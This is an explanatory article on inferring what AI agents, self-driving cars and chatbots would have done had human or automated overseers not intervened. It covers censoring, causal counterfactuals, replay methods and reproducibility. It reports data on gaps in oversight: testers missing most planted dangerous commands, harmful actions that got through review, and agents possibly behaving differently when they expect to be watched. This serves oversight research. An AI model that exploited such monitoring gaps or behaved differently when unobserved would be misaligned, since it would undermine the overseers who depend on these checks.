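# Inferring what an AI would have done after a human overseer intervened

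## What a human intervention hides

Many AI systems work under a person who can stop them. Self-driving cars carry a safety driver during testing, coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer) ask permission before risky steps, and some companies have staff check a chatbot's replies before customers read them. When the person steps in, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, though developers often need to know. For example, a company deciding whether to remove the safety driver needs the accident rate of the car alone, but its test record contains only the accident rate of the car and driver together.

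In every setting, an *overseer* is the person or supervising system that can stop, replace or correct what the AI does. An *intervention* is the act of doing so, and the *counterfactual* is what would have happened without it.

Suppose a van pulls out of a side street in front of a self-driving car, and the safety driver brakes, stopping the car well short of the van. Without the driver, the software might have braked half a second later, swerved, or hit the van. In another case, a reviewer denies a coding agent's request to run a command that deletes a folder, but the folder may have held only temporary files. In a third, a support worker reads a chatbot's draft promising a customer a refund in two days, changes "two" to "ten" and sends it, so the customer replies to the worker's version instead of the chatbot's.

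| Case | The AI's next action | The AI's later actions | The consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety driver brakes | Missing, unless the log keeps the car's planned motion apart from its actual motion | Missing | Missing; the log contains the result of the driver's braking |
| A reviewer denies an agent's command | In the log, as the text of the command | Missing; the log contains what the agent did after the refusal | Missing; the command never ran |
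| A person rewrites a chatbot's reply | In the log, if the software keeps the original draft | Missing; later replies build on the rewritten text | Missing; the customer never saw the draft |

The exact text of a denied command or rejected reply is often preserved, so an investigator knows what the AI was about to do and only has to estimate what would have happened next. When a human takes over from the AI, the record of what it was about to do can be lost too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, therefore recommends logging the motion the AI proposed separately from the motion the machine executed, and recording what triggered the takeover. It also recommends counting a run as assisted if a human rescued it, even if the AI finishes the last stretch by itself.

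After an overseer denies an action, the rest of the log records how the AI responded to the denial, which is easy to mistake for what it would have done without one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a second AI agent reviews any action that reaches outside a restricted workspace. In the paper's illustrative snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3. In all 7 cases Codex had received a refusal with reasons, so the log doesn't show what it would have done if the action had been approved.

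Some interventions never reach the log. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions but could identify a disagreement only where the developer voiced it in the chat. A developer who silently discards the agent's work, or opens the file and fixes it by hand, leaves no trace in the conversation. Whole sessions can also be missing. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from public code repositories, which would not include a session if the user abandoned the agent's output entirely. The collected sessions had a mean success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up a tenth of the true total and each scored zero, the mean would be 65.9; at three tenths it would be 51.2.

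### Censoring

Statisticians call this kind of gap *censoring*, the loss of an outcome from the record because observation ended first. Here, the intervention ends observation of what the AI would have done on its own. *Empirical Risk Minimization under Random Censorship* (Ausset and Clémençon, 2019) gives the standard form. Let *Y* be the time until some event and *C* the time at which observation stops. The record contains the earlier of the two, min(*Y*, *C*), and a marker for which it was. For a coding agent, *Y* could be the number of steps until the run does harm (infinite if it never would) and *C* the step at which the overseer intervenes. If the overseer stops a run after 40 harmless steps, an analyst learns only that *Y* is greater than 40.

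How far this distorts an estimate depends on why observation stopped. If a faulty server had stopped 100 of 1,000 runs at random, the other 900 would be a fair sample, and an analyst could exclude the stopped runs. Standard corrections rely on a similar assumption. *Data mining for censored time-to-event data* (2014), a study that predicts heart disease from health records, gives extra weight to patients with complete follow-up to represent those who were lost to follow-up. Its method assumes that when a patient drops out is independent of when heart disease occurs.

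Overseers break that assumption because they step in where they expect trouble. The censoring is then *informative*, meaning that the interruption is evidence about how the run would have ended. The same problem arises in hospitals. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, consider models that learn to score how ill patients are from whether they later suffered a disaster such as septic shock. A high-risk patient whom doctors treat in time may never suffer the disaster. If doctors reliably treat a group of such patients, the model learns to rate their symptoms as low risk, and a hospital that later relied on the score might leave such patients untreated. A model trained on agent logs can make the same mistake. If reviewers always stop commands that touch a live customer database, no run in the log ends with a damaged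 database, and a model trained on the log will rate those commands as safe.

Robots that learn while they work can build this error into what they learn. *TORL-VLA* (2026) studies a robot arm that practises closing a latch, placing a cup and handling an egg, with a person ready to take over when the arm is about to fail, gets stuck or makes unsafe contact. Such a system estimates the value of each action from what follows it. If a clumsy grip forces a takeover and the task then succeeds, the usual calculation gives the grip some of the credit. *TORL-VLA* adds a second, "intervention-censored" estimate, which ignores everything after the handover and applies a fixed penalty to the action before it. This prevents the false credit, but it also counts every takeover against the robot, which is a strong assumption to carry over to other settings.

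### An intervention is not proof of an error

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) report in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that only a tiny fraction of disengagements (any event in which a car leaves its automated driving mode) happen for safety reasons. When Waymo simulated what the cars would have done next, fewer than 0.1% of cases resulted in contact.

The data on motives are better for coding agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports how often users interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages, and more experienced users in around 9%. The more experienced users also let the agent run without step-by-step approval more often, which gives them more opportunities to interrupt it partway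 through, and they may be giving it harder work. The higher rate therefore probably doesn't mean that the agent makes nearly twice as many mistakes for them.

The same study used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to sort the reasons behind a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. But in 7% the user had received enough help to go on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed. Those last three groups, about a fifth of the total, involve no fault in the agent's work. The 32% mixes the agent's own mistakes with cases where it went wrong only because nobody had told it something. These shares are rough because the published reasons cover about two thirds of interruptions and the users were not asked.

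Baumann and colleagues found a similar rate in their Claude Code sessions, where users interrupted 4.5% of turns. On 45.7% of turns, users let the agent finish and then objected. Users interrupted disproportionately often when the agent left its planning mode. That step makes up 0.1% of the agent's tool calls (its uses of software tools), but it was the last call before the stop in 14.7% of interrupted turns. At that point the agent has a plan but has not started to carry it out in code. The user may have spotted a serious mistake, or may just prefer another design. Either way, the session can look like a failure. Among the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common patterns was that the user ended the session before the agent could deliver anything.

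To learn whether an interrupted run would have gone well, someone has to run it without the interruption. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA*, using AI supervisors that watched AI workers in a simulated back office handling refunds and stock. Each supervisor could replace one action per run. The study included 25 successful runs that were stable, meaning that the worker succeeded again at least four times in five when restarted from an earlier point with its own original action. Each of the five supervisors intervened in between 1 and 8 of these runs, and in at least 59 of the 62 runs heading for failure. An intervention was therefore strong evidence of trouble ahead, though some were false alarms. The false alarms did little damage in that environment, but interventions can do more harm elsewhere. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), continuous intervention by an automatic controller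 lowered a tool-using agent's benchmark score, and the average gain turned positive only with a rule that handed control back after three repeated choices.

The absence of an intervention is weak evidence too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. "Auto mode", an automatic check that reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The check stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, testers stopped 6 that the check let through, and 110 got past both. Testers also became less attentive over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about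 5% after 50 or more prompts.

There are reasons to discount the human figure somewhat, since the testers worked in a purpose-built environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic makes the product that came out ahead. The trial also doesn't measure how often humans raise false alarms, because the planted command was always dangerous. Still, the figure is consistent with ordinary use, in which Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, and the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, so they can be critical when they read closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, so the lack of a denial in those sessions shows only that nobody was asked.

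Some harmful actions get through. Among sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged for review, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the trial.

### A thousand agent runs

In a hypothetical example, a company has the logs of 1,000 agent runs. A human overseer interrupted 100 of them. Of the 900 the overseer left alone, 18 ended in harm. The company wants to know what share of all 1,000 runs would have ended in harm if nobody had intervened.

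| What the analyst does with the 100 interrupted runs | Calculation | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 18 / 900 | 2.0% |
| Counts them all as safe | 18 / 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Counts them all as harmful | (18 + 100) / 1,000 | 11.8% |
| Supposes that 30 would have ended in harm | (18 + 30) / 1,000 | 4.8% |

The harm rate without interventions is (18 + *h*) / 1,000, where *h* is the unknown number of interrupted runs that would have ended in harm. Because *h* is between 0 and 100, the rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%, limits that statisticians call bounds. Analysts drop the interrupted runs by default when they filter a log for "complete" runs. This seemingly neutral choice gives the right rate only if *h* is 2, meaning that the runs the overseer interrupted were no more dangerous than the rest.

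If *h* is 30, the interrupted runs were fifteen times as likely as the others to be headed for harm, and leaving them out gives less than half the true rate of 4.8%. The overseer stopped 30 of the 48 runs that would have ended in harm, along with 70 that would have ended well. The counts in the log fit a much less attentive overseer equally well, so the true rate can't be determined from them alone. An overseer who caught danger as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would have stopped about 3 harmful runs and missed the same 18, and the true rate would be about 2.1%.

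There are broadly three ways to estimate *h*. *Replay* restores the recorded state at the moment of intervention and lets the same AI continue from there, as Canale and Soulis did with their back-office workers. *Simulation* uses a model to supply the responses of other drivers, tools or users, because the recorded responses may no longer fit once the AI takes a different path. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) addresses this problem for the people who work with coding agents. *Statistical inference* uses similar runs that the overseer left alone to estimate how the interrupted runs would have gone, and it works only as far as the log contains whatever made the overseer treat the two groups differently.

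## Stating exactly what "would have done" means

In the example of 1,000 agent runs, the harm rate depended on *h*, the number of interrupted runs that would have ended in harm if nobody had intervened. But "if nobody had intervened" has several meanings, and *h* can change depending on which one is used.

Drug trials have a similar problem. If a patient in a trial of one painkiller also takes a second, the final pain score no longer reflects the trial drug alone. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on such cases, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), recommends that researchers first define the *estimand*, a precise description of the quantity they want to estimate. It warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the patient might go without the medication when none is available or might not need it. Likewise, "if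 nobody had intervened" could describe a run with no overseer present, or a run that gave the overseer no reason to step in. A company deciding whether to remove its overseer needs the first meaning, because the second replaces the troubled run with a better one.

In the FDA's terms, several of the harm rates calculated earlier are correct but measure something other than what the company needs. The highest, 11.8%, is how often a run either ends in harm or needs an intervention. The lowest, 1.8%, is the harm rate for the AI and the overseer together, if all the interrupted runs ended safely. The 2.0% rate covers only the runs that this particular overseer left alone. The company needs what the guidance calls a hypothetical strategy, which uses the outcome each run would have had in a stated scenario without the intervention.

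### Five choices

A *potential outcome* is the result a run would have under a given treatment, whether or not anyone observes it. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) write *Y*ₜ(*a*; π) for the final outcome if the overseer does *a* at point *t* (1 for intervening, 0 for holding back) and follows the rule π afterwards. The *prefix*, the recorded history up to *t*, stays fixed. Here *Y* is 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. The rule π₀ is never to intervene, and *g* is the rule that applied when the log was made.

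The remaining choices need four more symbols. *N* is the AI's next action, and *R* is its whole remaining course of action. *w* is 1 if the AI expects an overseer to be watching and 0 if it doesn't. *k* is how long after *t* the investigator keeps counting harm.

| Choice | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the AI's course? | The next action: *N*ₜ(0) | Everything from then on: *R*ₜ(0; π₀) |
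| How long does the overseer hold back? | Just this once: *Y*ₜ(0; *g*) | For the rest of the run: *Y*ₜ(0; π₀) |
| Behaviour or harm? | What the AI does: *R*ₜ(0; π₀) | Whether harm results: *Y*ₜ(0; π₀) |
| Does the AI expect to be watched? | Yes: *Y*ₜ(0; π₀, *w* = 1) | No: *Y*ₜ(0; π₀, *w* = 0) |
| How long a horizon? | Short: *Y*ₜ(0; π₀, *k* = 10 seconds) | Long: *Y*ₜ(0; π₀, *k* = 30 days) |

The next action, *N*ₜ(0), is often already in the log. The actions after it are harder to establish, because each depends on the response to the previous one.

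The second choice can change the harm rate a lot. Suppose *h* is 30 when the overseer never intervenes. If the overseer skipped only one intervention in each of those 30 runs and stopped 20 of them at a later step, 10 would end in harm. The rate would be (18 + 10) / 1,000, or 2.8%, compared with 4.8% with no interventions. In a run with several interventions, the investigator also has to say which one to remove. By the third intervention, the AI has already received two corrections, which are part of the prefix.

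The two versions also need different amounts of data. In one of their experiments, Sawarni and colleagues had a customer-service agent propose actions in a simulated shop, and a virtual coin toss decided whether a second model would review each proposal. Comparing the reviewed and unreviewed proposals gives the effect of one review when later reviews are still left to chance. The effect of one review with none afterwards is harder to estimate because, with ten proposals still to come, only about one run in 1,000 would have no further review. The researchers therefore estimated it with a statistical model of how the effect varies between situations. To check the model, they ran nine rules of the form "review every proposal of this type" 456 times each and compared the results with never reviewing. For eight of the nine rules, the directly measured benefit fell inside the model's 95% interval.

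An investigator has to reconstruct more of the world to infer harm than to infer behaviour. Deleting a folder without checking its contents is the same behaviour whether the folder held temporary files or the only copy of a customer's records. A developer who wants to correct the agent's habits may need only *R*, while an insurer needs *Y*, which depends on what was in the folder.

If the agents in the log knew about the overseer, even the 900 uninterrupted runs show only how agents behave when they expect to be watched. The 18 harmful runs among them are then an observed count for *w* = 1. For *w* = 0, where the company removes the overseer and tells the agents so, the number of harmful runs among the 900 must also be estimated.

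The right horizon depends on the kind of harm. Ten seconds may be enough to learn whether a car would have hit a van, but an agent's mistake in a billing database may stay hidden until the next invoices go out. A longer horizon can raise the number of harmful runs but never lower it, and it requires more assumptions about what happens in between, such as whether someone would have noticed the mistake and fixed it.

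### One run or many runs like it

After making all five choices, an investigator still has to decide whether to ask about many runs or one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates what usually happens after an action from what would have happened in one particular episode. A company setting a policy on overseers needs to know how often runs like these end in harm, while someone investigating a single incident wants to know whether this car would have hit this van.

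The answers can differ because the record of a case contains evidence about that case. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) gives the example of a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for regular scans. A court needs to know the probability that the scans would have saved her. If she died soon after the refusal, her cancer was probably more aggressive than that of a patient who died two years later, so scans would have been less likely to help. An average over all patients whose insurers refused to pay doesn't take into account how soon she died.

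The same applies to an interrupted agent. After denying a deletion, the overseer might open the folder and find only temporary files. The files were there before the denial, so an estimate for this particular run should take them into account, even though the overseer found them afterwards.

### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* provides a formal way to carry such evidence over. In the model, a fixed function computes each variable from its causes and a noise term *U*, which stands for everything else that affects it, including chance. For an agent's action, the function could be written as action = *f*(prompt, *U*). Once *U* has a value, the result is no longer random. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out three steps for answering a counterfactual question with such a model:

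1. *Abduction:* infer which values of *U* could have produced what actually happened.
2. *Action:* change the part of the model that the question is about, for example by approving the command that the overseer denied.
3. *Prediction:* compute the result from the changed model, using the inferred values of *U*.

In the folder example, we infer that the folder held only temporary files (abduction), suppose the deletion was approved (action), and conclude that the user would have lost nothing of value (prediction). Without abduction, we would be describing a new run of the same kind, in which the folder might contain anything.

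The function *f* is hard to choose because, when an agent picks at random among several actions, many different functions produce the same frequencies. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposes one that works for any number of options. For each option *i*, with probability *p*ᵢ, the method draws a random number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and converts it into *g*ᵢ = −log(−log *u*ᵢ), called Gumbel noise. It then chooses the option with the largest log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ, which selects each option with probability *p*ᵢ. To compute a counterfactual, it keeps the same noise, substitutes the new probabilities and chooses again.

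Oberst and Sontag favoured this method because it has a property they call *counterfactual stability*. Suppose option *i* occurred, and a change in circumstances turns each option's probability *p* into *p*′. Stability means the outcome can switch to another option *j* only if the change multiplies *j*'s probability by a larger factor than *i*'s, that is, if *p*′ⱼ/*p*ⱼ > *p*′ᵢ/*p*ᵢ.

### An agent that deleted a folder

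Suppose an agent's prompt mentions that a person is reviewing its commands. Under this prompt, the agent deletes a folder with probability 0.3 and asks the user first with probability 0.7. In the run under investigation, it chose to delete. Without the sentence about the reviewer, both probabilities would be 0.5. Would the agent still have chosen to delete?

Under the Gumbel-max model with the same noise, the AI would certainly choose to delete. It chose deletion the first time, so log 0.3 + *g*(delete) was greater than log 0.7 + *g*(ask). This means *g*(delete) exceeded *g*(ask) by more than log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With equal probabilities, *g*(delete) only has to be greater than *g*(ask). The stability condition gives the same answer, since the probability of deleting rose by two thirds while the probability of asking fell.

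If the sampling noise is drawn afresh, the answer is 0.5. A third model reverses the relationship. It draws one number *u* between 0 and 1, and the agent deletes if *u* is below 0.3 under the original prompt but if *u* is above 0.5 under the changed one. Under this model, an agent that deleted under the original prompt would certainly have asked under the changed one. The table applies all three models to 100 runs, 30 of which ended in deletion under the original prompt.

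| Model | Of the 30 that deleted, how many still delete | Of the 70 that asked, how many now delete | Deletions under the changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Fresh noise | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Reversed noise | 0 | 50 | 50 |

All three models predict 30 deletions per 100 runs under the original prompt and 50 under the changed one, so no amount of data on how often the agent deletes can distinguish them. The models differ only in what one run would do under both prompts, and each run in the log has only one prompt. Statisticians say such a quantity is not *identifiable*. In this example, the frequencies are compatible with any answer from 0 to 1.

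Assuming stability would determine the answer here, because every stable model gives the same answer as Gumbel-max when there are only two options. Haugh and Singal found that Gumbel-max is not the only stable model when there are three or more, so an investigator who accepts stability may still be left with a range of answers.

They also show that stability can allow outcomes it seems meant to rule out. In their example, a treatment raises the chance of the best outcome from 0.5 to 0.6, lowers the chance of a middling one from 0.3 to 0.2, and leaves the chance of a bad one at 0.2. Suppose a patient had the middling outcome without treatment, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. Stability still allows the bad outcome under treatment, because its probability stayed the same while the middling outcome's fell. Judging whether stability is a reasonable assumption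 therefore requires knowledge of the particular case.

The range grows when decisions follow one another. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) note that without extra assumptions, the limits for a single step are often loose or run from 0 to 1, and that this uncertainty compounds over later steps. Even fairly tight limits become wide. If the chance of staying on a given path could be as low as 0.8 at each step, after ten steps it could be as low as 0.11. Lally and colleagues narrow the limits by assuming stability and that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual. They look for conclusions that hold under every model that fits the data and these assumptions. They warn that assuming Gumbel-max from the start, as many studies do, can lead to invalid conclusions.

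Errors in the model's probabilities also carry over to the counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records, fitted a model to what remained, and derived a new treatment policy from it. In the Gumbel-max counterfactuals, this policy did better than the one actually used, although it was in fact much worse. According to these counterfactuals, about 10% of the patients had died but would most likely have lived under the new policy. One patient's chart showed why this was wrong. The new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model had no information about glucose. Oberst and Sontag recommend using such counterfactuals to pick out cases for experts to review.

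### When recorded noise settles the question

For an AI's own choices, the developer may know the right model of chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software called a sampler picks one using random numbers. If the developer knows how the sampler works and has kept its random numbers, they don't need to assume a function *f*, because the sampler's code is that function.

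*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) describes a Gumbel-max sampler that saves the state of the random number generator at every token. After someone edits part of a reply, the sampler can regenerate the original noise for each later position. Saving only the seed, the number that starts the generator, is not enough. If an investigator restarts the model from the seed halfway through a reply, the first new token gets the random numbers that originally produced the reply's first token, and every later token gets the wrong numbers too.

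The researchers tested this on two small open models, changing one token in each of 2,000 replies, twice per reply. The rest of the reply stayed closer to the original text with the original noise than with fresh noise. They also tried a standard sampler that lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a single random number lands. It produces each token as often as Gumbel-max does, but its counterfactual replies differed more from the originals. An investigator therefore has to use the agent's own sampler, because a Gumbel-max replay of an agent that used a different one can give the wrong answer about what that agent would have done.

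Even a correct replay applies only to the exact change the investigator made. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and kept the noise the same. The new story matched the old one for a while but ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. If an agent's actions are this sensitive to small details, one replay is a poor guide to how it would act in similar situations.

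An intervention also raises the problem of how to recover the random numbers that the sampler had not yet used. If the agent had its own random number generator and the log contains the generator's state, an investigator can reproduce them even if the overseer ended the run. If the agent shared a generator with other users' requests, the numbers it would have received depended on the timing of those requests, so those numbers are probably lost.

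Some methods infer the noise when nobody recorded it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) infers noise that could have produced a student's essay, then reuses it with a different target score to generate a similar essay of higher or lower quality. Many noise values fit the same text, so inferred noise usually gives a probability rather than the definite yes or no that recorded noise would give. If the agent in the folder example had asked the user, noise inferred under the Gumbel-max model would give a 2/7 chance, or about 0.29, of deletion under the changed prompt.

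Noise in the world outside the AI is not recorded. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, address this for an agent that configures a mobile phone network and reports on the result. They asked what the agent would have reported if the operator had given a different instruction. The agent used a Gumbel-max sampler, so its own noise was available. For the phone network, they trained a neural network to infer which random conditions in a simplified simulator would best explain the measurements, then reran the simulator with the agent's new settings.

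In 100 test cases, a language model judged which of the resulting reports was closest to the true counterfactual report. It chose this method's report in 92 cases. In the other 8, it chose a report from a fresh run of the network, which ignored the original episode. The network was a more detailed simulator, and the researchers obtained the true counterfactual by rerunning it with the same random seed. A real network can't be rerun this way, so the result shows that the method can recover hidden conditions when they exist in a form someone can hold fixed. It gives less reason for confidence about customers or other drivers.

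An investigator can state definitely what the AI would have done in a particular run if they have the same model, its sampler and the recorded noise, and if the world's responses are known or make no difference. Otherwise, they should report a distribution, for example that the agent deleted the folder in 12 of 20 fresh continuations from the same prefix. Producing these continuations requires restoring the recorded state, which has practical difficulties.

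### Rates without single events

Estimating a harm rate usually doesn't require knowing whether each run would have ended in harm. In the folder example, all three models of chance gave 50 deletions per 100 runs. For each of its 100 interrupted runs, the company can therefore estimate the probability that a continuation from that prefix would end in harm, then add up the probabilities. If the probability were 0.1 for 60 of the runs and 0.6 for the other 40, the expected number of harmful runs would be 6 + 24 = 30. On this reading, *h* is an expected number, and the actual count would vary by chance, typically by about 4 in either direction if the runs are independent.

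Some rates depend on single events. To learn how often interventions ruin runs that would have gone well, an investigator needs each run's outcome both with and without the intervention. Similarly, in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study how often an expert who was right alone would have been wrong if software had limited them to a shortlist of answers.

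This rate can be calculated if, for the same expert and case, shortening a list that still contains the right answer never turns a right choice into a wrong one. Nobody can test that assumption, because it compares two choices by the same person in identical circumstances. Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker version, in which shortening such a list never lowers experts' average success. Experiments can test this version, but it gives only lower and upper limits on the rate.

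## Running the AI again from the moment of intervention

The most direct way to estimate how likely each of the company's 100 interrupted runs was to end in harm is to replay it several times. Drawing several continuations from the same prefix, to see how often each outcome occurs, is called *resampling*. The procedure has six steps:

1. Recover what the AI had at the moment of intervention: the exact model version, the prompt and conversation, its memory, its sampling settings, and the state of the files and systems it could reach.
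2. Remove every trace of the intervention, including any denial message.
3. Check that the restored state reproduces the log.
4. Let the AI's original action go ahead, then draw several continuations.
5. Score each continuation by the same rule as the uninterrupted runs.
6. Report the share that ended in harm, with an interval.

For the denied deletion, the investigator copies the folder and the conversation from just before the denial, runs the deletion on the copy, shows the agent the output and lets it continue. The agent doesn't choose again between deleting and asking, because the log already contains its choice. To estimate the harm rate with no overseer, the investigator also has to switch off the reviewer for the rest of the run, because the reviewer might otherwise deny the next command.

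### What the log has to contain

Someone has to record most of this during the run. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that the text of a conversation isn't enough to reconstruct hidden state, irreversible operations or outside services that have since changed.

| Item | What its absence costs |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The continuations may come from a different AI, and drawing more of them doesn't help |
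| Everything sent to the model, including instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved documents | The AI starts from different information and may act differently for that reason alone |
| The AI's memory from earlier sessions, as it stood at the time | Today's memory may include notes about the intervention |
| Sampling settings | The continuations may vary more or less than the AI's real behaviour did |
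| State of the random number generators | The investigator can estimate rates, but can't say what this particular run would have done |
| A snapshot of the environment, or its starting state and every action since | Someone has to simulate the consequences |
| Each tool request and response | Nobody can check the restored state against the original |
| The action the AI proposed, and how the overseer intervened | The investigator has to resample the action too, and may miss some traces |

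The model version that ran can easily become unknown or unavailable. Developers often request a model by an alias, a name that the provider can point at a new version. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 November 2026 records that the alias "chat-latest" had moved to a new version and that OpenAI will keep updating it. A log with only the alias is therefore not enough to identify the version that ran. Providers can also remove a version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that OpenAI gave developers six months' notice before removing its older image models on 1 December 2026. An investigator may therefore have only a few months to replay an incident.

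The most important sampling setting is *temperature*, which controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. Some providers no longer let developers set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward ignore temperature and two related settings. This has little effect on a replay as long as the provider's own settings stay the same, since the original run used them too.

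### Restoring the state and checking it

An investigator can rebuild the state by repeating the recorded steps or load it from a snapshot. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Repair or Resample?* with SymTrace, a tool for systems in which several AI agents work together. While the agents run, SymTrace records each request to a model or tool and the response. To replay a run, it restarts the agents' software from the beginning and supplies the recorded responses instead of live ones until it reaches the chosen point. If the software makes a request that doesn't match the log, the replay stops.

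This method needs no snapshot, but it restores only what the agents saw. If an agent saved a file early in the run, SymTrace returns the recorded message that the save succeeded but does not create the file. A continuation that tries to open the file will fail for a reason unrelated to the AI. To avoid this, the investigator has to reset the environment and perform the save again, or restore a copy of the service that held the file.

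Snapshots can be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the AI with a fixed script, so only the environment could vary. They restored each snapshot five times and confirmed that the copies were byte-for-byte identical to the original. In every state, the five copies then behaved exactly like one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

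The snapshot had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. When the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the original. Investigators therefore have to compare restored copies with the log, not only with each other. Checking only final results wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the script retried failed calls and ended with the same grade every time. In a second environment, the software ignored the restored database files and kept using a version in memory, without showing any error.

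How closely the rerun must match the original conditions depends on what is being estimated. A claim about one particular run requires the same tool failures at the same moments, but a harm rate can be estimated with different failures if they occur as often as before.

### Removing the traces

Rewinding to the moment before the intervention removes most traces of it, since the denial message and the AI's reaction come later. Traces remain in anything the rewind doesn't cover, such as a note in the AI's long-term memory or a file that the overseer repaired by hand. Messages and files have to be restored together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that combining a corrected history with a still-damaged environment creates a situation the agent would not have met.

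Some questions require editing the prefix. To learn how the agent would act if it didn't expect to be watched, the investigator has to delete the sentence about the reviewer from the agent's instructions. Some providers restrict such edits. Models such as Claude Fable 5.1 reason before they act, and developers send that reasoning back with later requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, a check confirms that nothing before a piece of reasoning has changed, and only the same model or a newer one can read that reasoning. A replay with edited instructions may therefore have to omit the agent's earlier reasoning.

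Any edit may also change behaviour just by making the text shorter or less natural. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tests for this in summaries that an agent writes for a successor, some of which contain rules that nobody gave. The researchers restored the environment and ran the successor four times with each version of a summary. One version replaced the suspect sentence with neutral filler, and a control version altered a different sentence of about the same length. If only the first edit changes what the successor does, the suspect sentence's content is probably the cause. An investigator who deletes a mention of the overseer can run the same kind of control.

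### Why the same model can give different answers

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes the sampler's randomness from variation from other sources, such as the servers that run the model or the tools it calls. A fixed seed controls only the sampler. Even at temperature zero, where the sampler makes no random choices, a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying, in September 2025, the main cause of differences between repeated runs. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each step. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if you add from left to right, but 101 if you add the two small numbers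 first. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the AI picks, and everything after that token may then change.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. An agent makes many calls to its model. If each of 60 calls had a 2.5% chance of changing, 78% of runs would contain at least one changed call. The effect is also largest for uncertain choices, which matter most to an investigator. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the numerical differences behind these changes hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that is 30% likely to delete a folder and 70% likely to ask first is in that range.

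People who run a model on their own hardware can largely prevent this. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have modes meant to make results independent of the batch. In tests by Xin and colleagues, these modes made each token take 1.6 to 10.3 times as long. With their system, Detent, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

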